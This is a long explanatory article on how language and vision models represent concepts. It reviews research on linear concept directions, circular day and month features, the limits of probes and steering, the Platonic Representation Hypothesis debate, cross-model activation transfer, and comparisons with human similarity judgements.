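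The exact solutions cover only linear networks with two concepts. However, the team also proved that two common types of non-linear step make directions less parallel, and they looked for this effect in Google's open model Gemma 4 E2B. They switched off the non-linear step in the block just before the measured activations and compared 18 pairs of languages, using 80 word pairs such as "man" and "hombre" for each. The differences between paired words became more parallel for all 18 language pairs. Probes transferred at least as well for 17 of them, although the average gain was only about one percentage point. The team also found that concept directions are more parallel in a later area of the macaque visual system than in an earlier one, so this format isn't limited to networks that learn from human text.

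### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts don't fit on a line. Language models arrange the months in a loop, for example. A position on a loop takes two coordinates, and neither means much alone. If the days of the week are arranged on a circle with Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found such circles for days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping sparse-autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test, because they could vary independently, but a circle of weekdays passes it fairly well. Each circle is still linear in a looser sense,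 because it lies in a two-dimensional subspace.

The team then asked models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. When the researchers moved the starting day or month to another point on its circle in an early layer, the answers changed almost as much as when they replaced the whole layer's activations. GPT-2 has the same circles but got only 8 weekday questions and 10 month questions right, so a suitable representation does not guarantee that a model can use it.

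These circles show that the one-direction picture is too simple, but they don't make the models look alien. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) traced the circles to a regularity in human writing: how often two months appear together depends only on the interval between them. They proved that this regularity produces a circle in simpler word-embedding models. The structure persisted even when they removed every sentence in which two months appeared together.

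A familiar shape can still mislead us about how a model computes. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February, rather than by going halfway round the circle of months. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. When the team copied the intermediate result from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, because changing the starting month changes the answer however the model does the arithmetic.

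Llama 3.1 8B also seems to represent the time of day somewhere other than in the gaps between days on the circle. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the representation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if positions between the days stood for times of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering up to halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by between one and two hours.

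### Probes can mislead

A probe is separate from the model, so its success shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls this a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes experiments in which researchers gave words arbitrary labels. Probes often learned these labels well, because the activations contain enough information to identify each word. To test whether a model uses a piece of information, the paper proposes removing it from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

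Steering also tests whether a direction affects behaviour, but it can't establish how the model normally works. Barez and colleagues point out that an added vector may alter several features at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds that directions can change between layers or languages, although they often still work well enough for steering.

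What a direction represents can even reverse within one conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few examples of reversed answers, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

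The probe may have found only which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, the team trained new probes with opposite-day examples included, so that the direction had to track the truth in both settings. These probes still worked on general questions in longer conversations, but they failed on questions about the conversation's own topic. After a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and described itself as a god, the probes scored false answers about chakras as factual. The researchers had replayed this conversation from a script, so the model hadn't written its own side. In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, and the scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed.

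Science-fiction stories had much less effect than role-play, and the smallest model tested, with 4 billion weights, changed little in the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues think the model may be representing what fits its current role. They tested only a few conversations. They also measured activations after the model had received an answer, so they could not easily check whether these representations affected its behaviour.

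If they are right, the direction still represents a concept people understand, which is what a character would say. This differs from the truth, but only in cases that the original probe never covered. A system whose goal was tied to this direction would start to favour falsehoods about chakras partway through the conversation.

### With a flexible enough translation, anything matches

These studies mostly use simple maps between activations and human concepts. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that a common test of what a network is computing becomes uninformative without some restriction of this kind on the maps.

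One of their examples is a sentence in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so that the next word should be "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task first works out whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and then uses the order to choose a name. To test whether a network follows this algorithm, researchers take these steps:

1. They convert the network's activations into new coordinates with an invertible function φ, and choose some of the coordinates to stand for the order of the names.
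2. They run the network on two sentences and copy those coordinates from one to the other.
3. They convert the result back into activations, let the network finish, and check whether it gives the name that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, some φ will pass this test for any algorithm that solves the task, even if the network works quite differently. The proof relies mainly on two of its assumptions. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations. This lets φ act as a lookup table that identifies the exact input, and therefore any fact about it. The second is that every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output. This lets φ convert the coordinates back into activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm requires. φ can therefore create the match even if the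 network never computes the order of the names.

In practice, too, a flexible non-linear φ gave almost perfect scores on Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. With a linear φ, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model improved. Random networks also produced easily labelled sparse-autoencoder features, but in this experiment restricting φ to linear maps largely removed the false match.

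Even a linear map may learn part of the task for itself, since the linear maps that Sutter and colleagues trained were sometimes more accurate than the network. They also admit that they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps. If a layer has 4,096 activations, a linear probe can fit any yes-or-no labelling of up to 4,097 inputs, unless the inputs are arranged in a special way. Researchers therefore need to test a map on new inputs, preferably of a different kind. In the task with Juana and Kristi, a non-linear map trained on one set of names did badly on sentences with different names.

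A translation into human concepts is evidence about a network only if the translation is simple and keeps working on new cases. Otherwise, someone could use the same method to "translate" an entirely alien mind or a random one.

### What a cheap translation is worth

Wentworth worried that a faithful translation of a human concept into a system's terms might be too long to fit inside the system. A concept direction is a very short translation. In Llama 3 8B, it is 4,096 numbers, or about one for every two million weights in the model. If a direction keeps working on unfamiliar cases, that is good evidence against this version of the worry for that concept. But the reversals in Gemma show that a short translation can look faithful for a long time and still represent a neighbouring concept instead.

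We learn much less from directions about whether a network's other concepts are human. Researchers find a direction by choosing a concept and collecting examples with and without it, so the method can succeed only with concepts that people already have. If Jiang and colleagues are right about why directions form, a strange concept that helped with prediction could have a direction as clear as the one for Spanish. But nobody could train a probe for it, because they wouldn't know how to label the examples.

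## Do separately trained models converge on the same representations?

Researchers can compare two networks without the labelled examples they would need to train a probe. They give both networks the same inputs and check whether the networks treat the same ones as similar. They don't need to know which concepts the networks use. If networks with different designs and training data group inputs in the same way, the choice of concepts is probably not arbitrary.

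Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that separately trained neural networks are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different kinds of data, such as images, text or sound. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who know the world only through shadows on the wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either should represent the same world that produced them. In 2026 several teams disputed how far the evidence supports the hypothesis.

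### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose networks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many other ways to fit the same data.

They also worked out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world made of separate events. They considered a contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. The best such learner gives any two observations a dot product equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

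PMI(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

Suppose a dog and a lead each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 0.5 per cent. That is 50 times as often as they would by chance, so their PMI is ln 50, or about 3.9. Unrelated things have a PMI of 0. If every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one description, two photographs occur together as often as the matching descriptions do, so a learner trained on photographs and another trained on descriptions would learn the same dot products.

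Real photographs and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that an image can hardly convey a belief in freedom of speech, and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. They suggested that two models would agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information. They also limited the argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a system built for one narrow task might do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality.

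*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the wording of the hypothesis, arguing that representations can't converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model is not itself a representation. The objection is fair, but researchers can still measure whether models are becoming more like one another.

### The original experiment

Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the results using mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item i, they listed the k other images whose activations in the vision model were most similar to its own, and the k other captions whose activations in the language model were most similar. The score is the share of items that the two lists have in common, averaged over all n items:

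overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

They set k to 10. If three of a beach photograph's ten nearest images correspond to three of its caption's ten nearest captions, the pair scores 0.3. They compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score, because nobody knew which layers should match.

Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models, and more detailed captions also increased the similarity. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks had representations more similar to one another. But the similarity scores between vision and language models reached only about 0.16, which means that an average of 1.6 out of ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong similarity obscured by noise or weak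 similarity with major differences still to explain.

An older measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the relations among the inputs instead of just the nearest ones. For each model, researchers fill an n × n table with the dot products between every pair of inputs, then adjust it so that every row and column averages zero. If the two tables are K and L:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

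CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, which runs from 0 to 1. Huh and colleagues preferred nearest neighbours partly because CKA also counts similarities between unrelated things. The exact similarity between a model's representations of an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

### How much agreement arises by chance

Either score has to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If the captions were shuffled so that each went with a random image, any given neighbour in one model's list would have a k/(n − 1) chance of being in the other's. The expected overlap would be 10/1,023, or about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance. This baseline is the same for every model, large or small.

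The baseline for CKA is not. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that it rises with a layer's width, the number of activations in it. If both models produce independent random vectors of width d, with equal variation in every direction, chance CKA is roughly (d/n) / (1 + d/n). For 1,024 inputs, this gives:

| Width of both layers | Chance CKA | Chance overlap (k = 10) |
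|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 4,096 | 0.8 | 0.01 |

Two models with nothing in common can still produce similar tables of dot products between inputs, because random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Each input's vector has a large dot product with itself and a small one with every other input's vector, so both tables have large numbers along the diagonal and small numbers elsewhere.

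Shi, Han and colleagues showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that, more generally, chance CKA is √(rᴬrᴮ) / (n − 1), where r is the effective number of dimensions in which a model's activations vary. For the random vectors above, r is about nd/(n + d), which gives the figures in the table. Real activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, so their chance scores are lower. But the chance score still depends on the model, so raw CKA scores can be higher for larger models even when their representations are no more similar.

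Keeping only the highest score from many layer pairs inflates the scores further. Two 10-layer models have 100 possible pairs, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If chance scores were independent and followed a normal distribution, the highest of 100 would on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. The effect is smaller in real models because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their scores aren't independent. In simulations of unrelated models, Gröger and colleagues found clearly higher best scores with 128 layers than with two.

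They corrected for both effects in three steps:

1. Shuffle the pairing of images and captions many times, and repeat the whole search for the best layer pair each time.
2. Find the threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed.
3. Convert the real score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to zero if s is below τ.

Suppose the raw score rises from 0.60 for a small model to 0.84 for a large one, while the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The corrected score is 0.2 for both models, so the apparent convergence disappears.

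Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of Wikipedia data. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they matched the vision models more closely on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were. The team concluded that models converge only on local neighbourhoods, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

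### What happens with more items to choose from

Even the agreement on neighbours may be less impressive than it looks. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, pointed out that 1,024 items is a very sparse sample of the world. If the sample contains only a few cars, a vision model and a language model will pick the same neighbours for a car because there is nothing closer. With a million items, they can make different but sensible choices. The vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

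The team compared the vision model DINOv2 with OpenLLaMA, an open language model with 3 billion weights. As they expanded the pool of possible neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, the overlap between the two models' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, and the overlap for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Most of the matches left in the larger pools were near-duplicates that their filter had missed. When they compared two language models or two vision models in the same way, the overlap stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger pool alone doesn't explain the drop.

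However, keeping k at 10 also makes the test more demanding as the pool grows. The ten nearest items make up about 1 per cent of a pool of 1,024, but less than 0.0001 per cent of a pool of 15 million. When Koepke and colleagues increased k with the pool to cover the nearest 1 per cent, the overlap held steady. Vision and language models seem to group items into the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

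Better language models may not close this gap. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original Wikipedia test with 55 language models, including many newer ones. Newer models that scored higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks did not show the increase in agreement that the older models had led people to expect. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. The team kept the vision side fixed, but saw the same levelling-off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

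One possible explanation is that captions leave out too much of the picture. To test this, the team used Google's Gemini model to write captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They measured agreement between two models by comparing how each ranked all the distances between images. Agreement between vision and language models rose until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at 51 to 58 per cent of the agreement between two vision models. So missing detail explains only part of the difference.

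Koepke and colleagues compare the models to animals with different senses, such as a tick that senses gradients of heat and a bat that senses echoes. This is a milder version of the worry about alien concepts. Two systems could both classify something as a car but differ in which other cars they rank as most similar to it. That would matter if someone used one system's similarity judgments to extend the other's goals to new cases.

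### Agreement about neighbours and agreement about distances

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Overlap compares only nearby items and ignores exact distances, while CKA compares all items and depends on their distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues had therefore not shown which difference matters.

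They introduced a score that covers the whole set of items but ignores exact distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the items into one network. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees. It rose with model capability even after correction for chance, so they concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

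They then asked whether the lengths of the shared links matched too. After putting the two models' distances on a common scale, they multiplied each shared link by a weight:

w = exp(−|ln(dᴬ/dᴮ)| / τ)

Here dᴬ and dᴮ are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. As τ shrank, the scores fell and their rise with capability flattened out. But the test becomes stricter very quickly. A link that is 10 per cent longer in one model than in the other has a weight of 0.91 when τ is 1, and less than 0.0001 when τ is 0.01, the setting the team called moderate. They also tried a τ of 0.0001. A flat trend at such settings shows that the models don't agree near-exactly on distances, but they may still agree roughly.

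In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that these teams had reached conflicting conclusions largely because their tests differ in strength. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every item's nearest neighbours. But Shi and colleagues proved that two idealised contrastive learners with different training objectives can agree on the order without agreeing on the distances. A squared distance of D in one becomes 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)) in the other, where t is a setting of the training objective. If t is 0.5, two pairs of items with squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first learner have squared distances of about 1.26 and 1.73 in the second. Both learners place the second pair farther apart than the first, but by different amounts.

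The team also found problems with the interpretation of results in each of the other studies. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the vision–language pairs that Shi and colleagues examined, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that the two trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour overlap and is weak evidence of global agreement. The team attributed the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at least partly to the finer scale of the test.

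Their objection to the correction for chance is less obvious. Shuffling the captions and repeating the search gives the best chance score from any layer pair, which may not be the pair that produced the best real score. These made-up figures show how that can reverse a trend:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Best real score | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Chance score for the same layer pair | 0.10 | 0.10 |
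| Highest chance score for any layer pair | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Corrected using the same layer pair | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Corrected using the highest chance score | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The large model has one layer with a very high chance score, so the correction lowers the model's score even though its best real score came from another layer. In Meta's LLaMA-1 family, Shi and colleagues found that the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict the drop from each model's activations separately, without comparing the models. When they chose the middle or last layer in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend in CKA.

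This weakens the case against global convergence but adds little to the case for it, so the question remains open. The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that vision and language models share broad categories, while models of the same modality have representations that are much more alike.

### Networks with the same outputs and different insides

Koepke and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Kumar and colleagues and by Smith and colleagues, which found that networks can behave the same way even when their internal representations don't match. So the fact that capable models often give the same answers doesn't show that they work in the same way.

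Two networks can produce identical outputs even if their representations differ in which items are closest together. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three items as A = (0, 0), B = (2, 0) and C = (0, 1). A's nearest neighbour is C. If we multiply the second neuron's activation by ten and divide the next layer's weights on it by ten, C moves to (0, 10) and A's nearest neighbour becomes B, but the network's outputs don't change.

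Whether networks differ in this way depends on their training. Shi and colleagues studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and rebuilds it. They proved that if training only reduces the reconstruction error, stretches like the one above depend on the random starting weights, and more data doesn't remove them. Adding a small penalty on large weights gives every run on the same data the same distances. But when the team tested trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's conditions, several of its predictions failed.

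### Putting one model's activations into another

A more direct test is whether one model can use another's representation in place of its own. In *Plato's Key*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters.

When a model completes "The capital of Germany is", its early and middle layers build a representation at the word "Germany", which its later layers use to retrieve the answer. The team took a different model's activations at the word "France", converted them, and substituted them for the first model's activations at "Germany". The swap worked if the first model then answered "Paris".

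To convert a vector z from model A to model B, they used this formula:

ẑ = μᴮ + sR(z − μᴬ)

This map subtracts model A's mean activations, applies a rotation R (which may include a reflection) and a single scale factor s, and adds model B's mean. It can turn or resize the whole arrangement, but it can't stretch one direction more than another, so it could not undo the change in the two-neuron example.

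Across 20 pairs of models, the median success rate was 41 per cent. When the team swapped in the model's own activations at "France", with no conversion, the median was 55 per cent. Converted activations from another model therefore worked about three quarters as often as the model's own.

A rotation between two layers of 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million free parameters, and the team fitted it on fewer than 5,000 facts, so it could have memorised much about them. But the team tested it on facts about subjects left out of the fitting, and random rotations or rotations fitted to shuffled pairs succeeded at most 2.2 per cent of the time. More flexible maps rarely helped, which is reassuring because a flexible enough map can make almost any two systems appear to match. A small neural network trained to do the conversion beat the rotation for one pair of models and did worse for 11.

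The rotations also work in sequence. Converting from model A to B and then to C achieved a median of 99 per cent of the success rate of converting directly from A to C. If each pair of models shared something different, going through B should have lowered the success rate more. Reducing each model's activations to 256 dimensions kept a median of 74 per cent of the full rotation's success rate. Much of what the models share therefore fits in a fairly small space.

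In some cases the other model's representation worked better than the model's own. A converted representation from another model recovered 18 per cent of the facts that a model stored but failed to recall.

These swaps are stronger evidence of shared concepts than a similarity score, because the receiving model has to use the representation to produce an answer. But the main test used only facts that both models could already recall, from 16 relations such as countries' capitals and books' authors, and ordinary subjects like these are probably among the easiest to share. *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues) proposes a linear map between steering vectors in different language models, which would extend the idea from facts to concepts that change how a model behaves. The models in both studies learned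 from human text, so the match may come from that text rather than from the world.

### Translation without matching examples

Cheng and colleagues needed pairs of activations for the same facts to find their rotation, but such pairs aren't always necessary. For example, someone with a map of three unnamed towns can work out which is which if they know how far apart each pair of towns really is, say 3, 4 and 6 miles. This works only if the map is accurate enough and the towns don't form a symmetrical shape, such as a triangle with three equal sides, which would make them impossible to tell apart.

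Researchers had used this idea for word embeddings, vectors that represent words, well before the current dispute. A rotation can translate between embeddings trained separately on two languages, and researchers could find that rotation without any translated word pairs. Jha and colleagues (2025) extended unpaired translation to the embeddings that different models produce for whole texts. According to Koepke and colleagues, Jha's team used cycle consistency, training the translation so that converting a vector into the other model's space and back returns roughly the original vector.

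Unpaired matching can also connect images and text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (October 2026), Balestriero and LeCun matched an image model to a text model using unpaired photographs and captions. On a test with 100 kinds of object, the correct name was among the top five guesses 64 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent by chance. The best earlier result with a language model was 56 per cent. But Koepke and colleagues point out that such tests use a limited set of categories. A hundred kinds of object are mostly easy to tell apart, so a rough map is enough to do well, just as it is enough to produce high neighbour overlap in a small sample.

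### A theorem and its conditions

Balestriero and LeCun also proved that certain joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) must converge. In the version they analysed, training pushes the network to give similar vectors to pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of the same scene. A second part of the training objective keeps the vectors spread out, so that the network can't give every input the same vector.

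The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states. Each modality identifies every state completely, so a photograph and a caption of the same state carry the same information. If training pairs up the same states with the same frequency in every modality, and the best solution is unique up to rotation, then networks trained separately on different modalities learn the same vectors up to rotation. This is because each input identifies a state, so each network's training problem can be rewritten in terms of states, and the rewritten problems are identical.

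The condition about uniqueness carries much of the weight. In November, Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, showed that it can fail in what looks like the ideal case, when both members of every pair show exactly the same state. Take a world with three equally common states, a dog, a cat and a car, and a network that gives each a single number. The numbers must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two possible solutions are:

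| | Dog | Cat | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| Network B | 0.71 | 0.71 | −1.41 |

If training pairs only dogs with dogs, cats with cats and cars with cars, both networks perform perfectly, because the two members of each pair always get the same number. But A puts the dog and the cat at opposite ends, with the car between them, while B treats the dog and the cat as identical. Flipping the signs, the one-dimensional equivalent of a rotation, doesn't make the networks match. If training sometimes pairs a dog with a cat, perhaps because they appear in similar scenes, B becomes the better solution.

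Li's result shows that agreement comes from the links that training makes between different things, so two systems that make different links may not agree. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes uniqueness. Balestriero and LeCun allowed for different links with a second theorem, which limits how far apart two networks can be when their pairs differ. The limit is larger when the pairs differ more, and when the best solution is less clearly separated from the alternatives.

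The theory also suggests why the representations in language models only partly match those in vision models. Balestriero and LeCun showed that predicting the next word is mathematically similar to training a JEPA on pairs made of the start of a document and its continuation. These two parts share wording and style as well as subject matter, whereas two independent captions of the same image share mainly the scene. A language model may therefore use some of its dimensions for features, such as wording and style, that no photograph could reveal.

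Their experiments fit this account. A text JEPA with 109 million weights, trained on text from 940 million web images, reached an overlap of 0.184 with DINOv2 on the original Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for the best language model they evaluated, which has 72 billion weights. On the same training text, the JEPA needed about 42 times fewer samples than next-word prediction to reach the same overlap. The choice of training pairs therefore strongly affects agreement, and scale alone is an inefficient way to increase it. But 0.184 is low, and it comes from the small test set that Koepke and colleagues criticised. The experiments also don't meet the first theorem's conditions, because a caption describes only part of a photograph, as both Li and the original pair note.

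Who chooses the pairs matters for the worry about alien concepts. When people decide which photographs or captions belong together, they give the network part of their own way of grouping things. A system that learns by acting would instead get many of its links from the consequences of its actions. Balestriero and LeCun's analysis doesn't cover models that predict what an action will lead to. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tested models that learn how a visual environment changes, and reported some evidence of convergence among them, within limits set by their architecture.

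## Is what models share also what people share?

Agreement among separately trained networks counts against the worry about alien concepts only if the networks also agree with people. To test this, researchers have to include human judgements or brain recordings in the same comparison as the models.

### How to compare a network's concepts with ours

The most common test for objects is the odd-one-out task. A participant sees three photographs and picks the object least like the other two. Nobody tells the participant what kind of similarity to use, so the third object affects how they compare the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. People may pair them when the third object is a table, because both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine are both drinks.

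The standard collection of photographs, THINGS, covers 1,854 kinds of object, which makes about 1.06 billion possible triplets. Its 12,340 participants made 4.7 million judgements, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). To fill in the rest, researchers give each object i a list of weights xᵢ on a few dozen dimensions, none of them negative, and adjust the weights until they predict people's choices. A common formula for the probability that people pair i with j when the third object is k is:

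P(i, j) = exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

Suppose there are only two dimensions, with these made-up weights:

| | Food | Drink |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1.5 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1.5 |
| Wine | 1 | 1.5 |
| Table | 0 | 0 |

The probability of pairing the tomato with the milk is 0.69 when the third object is the table and 0.13 when it is the wine.

Researchers can give a network the same test. They feed it the three photographs, find the two whose activations are most similar, and count the third as its choice. Guessing would match a person's choice 33 per cent of the time. People agree with each other only about 68 per cent of the time, according to *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), so that is roughly the best score a model could get. The open language model Llama 3 70B scored lower.

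Typicality ratings test finer distinctions. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people how good an example of a category each item was. They rated a robin as a very typical bird, for instance. Researchers can check whether a model ranks items in the same order.

To compare a model with brain recordings, researchers usually fit a weighted sum of the model's features to the activity of neurons, then test how well it predicts the response to new images. This test is more forgiving than the odd-one-out task because the fitting can give little weight to features that the brain lacks.

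### What 162 vision models have in common

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked which parts of their representations models share. They ran 162 vision models, with many different designs and training tasks, on 22,248 THINGS photographs, 12 for each kind of object. For each model they made a table S of the similarities between every pair of photographs, and approximated it as:

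S ≈ WWᵀ

W has one row for each photograph and 50 columns, with no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries give the strength of that dimension in each photograph. Every model's dimensions describe the same photographs, so the team could compare them directly. The team paired each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity (squared cosine) to its partners, corrected so that chance agreement gives about 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

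The 8,100 scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs of the method on a single model typically had an agreement of about 0.84 with each other, so even the most widely shared dimensions varied a good deal between models.

The team then took 1,059 representative dimensions and showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each. People found nothing in common among the photographs 78 per cent of the time for the least shared dimensions, but only 4 per cent of the time for the most shared. Of the most shared dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a concept, such as animals or food, whether or not the photographs looked alike. The method may favour dimensions that people can name, but it treated shared and unshared dimensions alike, so such a bias can't easily explain the difference.

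Models with more widely shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting activity in macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that responds to objects. Weak models that did badly on everything could produce correlations like these, and 25 of the 162 models were trained on narrow tasks such as removing noise from images.

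A comparison within each model avoids this problem. The more widely shared half of a model's dimensions matched people's choices 42 per cent of the time on average, and the other half 37 per cent. The best possible score is 68 per cent, so the shared half covers about a quarter of the distance from guessing to that ceiling, and the other half about a tenth. The dimensions that models share are therefore closer to what people share than their other dimensions are, but still far from matching it.

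Removing an unshared dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's object similarities about as much as removing a widely shared one. Some unshared dimensions may be noise from the method, but the rest help to organise how a model represents objects, and people mostly can't say what they are.

Bigger or more accurate models did not have more universal dimensions, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models converge as they become more capable. But training on human similarity judgements raised universality in eight of nine models, so making a model's representations more like people's also made them more like other models'.

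### The same categories, arranged differently

A network can sort objects into our categories while relying on different properties from the ones we use. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, gave the odd-one-out task to VGG-16, an older image classifier. They derived 70 dimensions from 20 million of its choices and 68 from the 4.7 million human judgements. Two raters labelled each dimension as about what things are, how they look, or both.

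Most of the human dimensions were about what things are. VGG-16 and four other networks had a larger share of dimensions about appearance, such as roundness or greenness, or about a mix of appearance and meaning. This fits the results from the 162 models, because each model has dimensions of both kinds and those about meaning are the ones that tend to recur in other models.

Training explains part of the difference between models and people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained one model to imitate human judgements and used it to adjust other models. The adjusted models matched people better at several levels of abstraction and also did better on other machine-learning tasks.

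Models that learn from language are closer to people in some respects. For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements from language models, including one that accepts images. The 66 dimensions derived from these judgements were interpretable to people and matched activity in human brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and places. Models that handle images as well as text made choices more like people's, according to Xinhua (2025).

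But these judgements are the models' answers, not their activations. A model that had learned from text how people compare objects could give human-like answers no matter how it represented the objects internally. Similarly, the actress in Yudkowsky and Soares's analogy can predict how drunk people will behave without being drunk herself.

Text also leaves some things out. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, by Xu, Peng and colleagues, compared models with people on about 4,442 word concepts. The models recovered features that don't depend on the senses or movement, but not those that do.

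*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more than 40 language models group things as people do, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments. The study sorted each model's representations of the items into clusters and scored how well these matched the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer.

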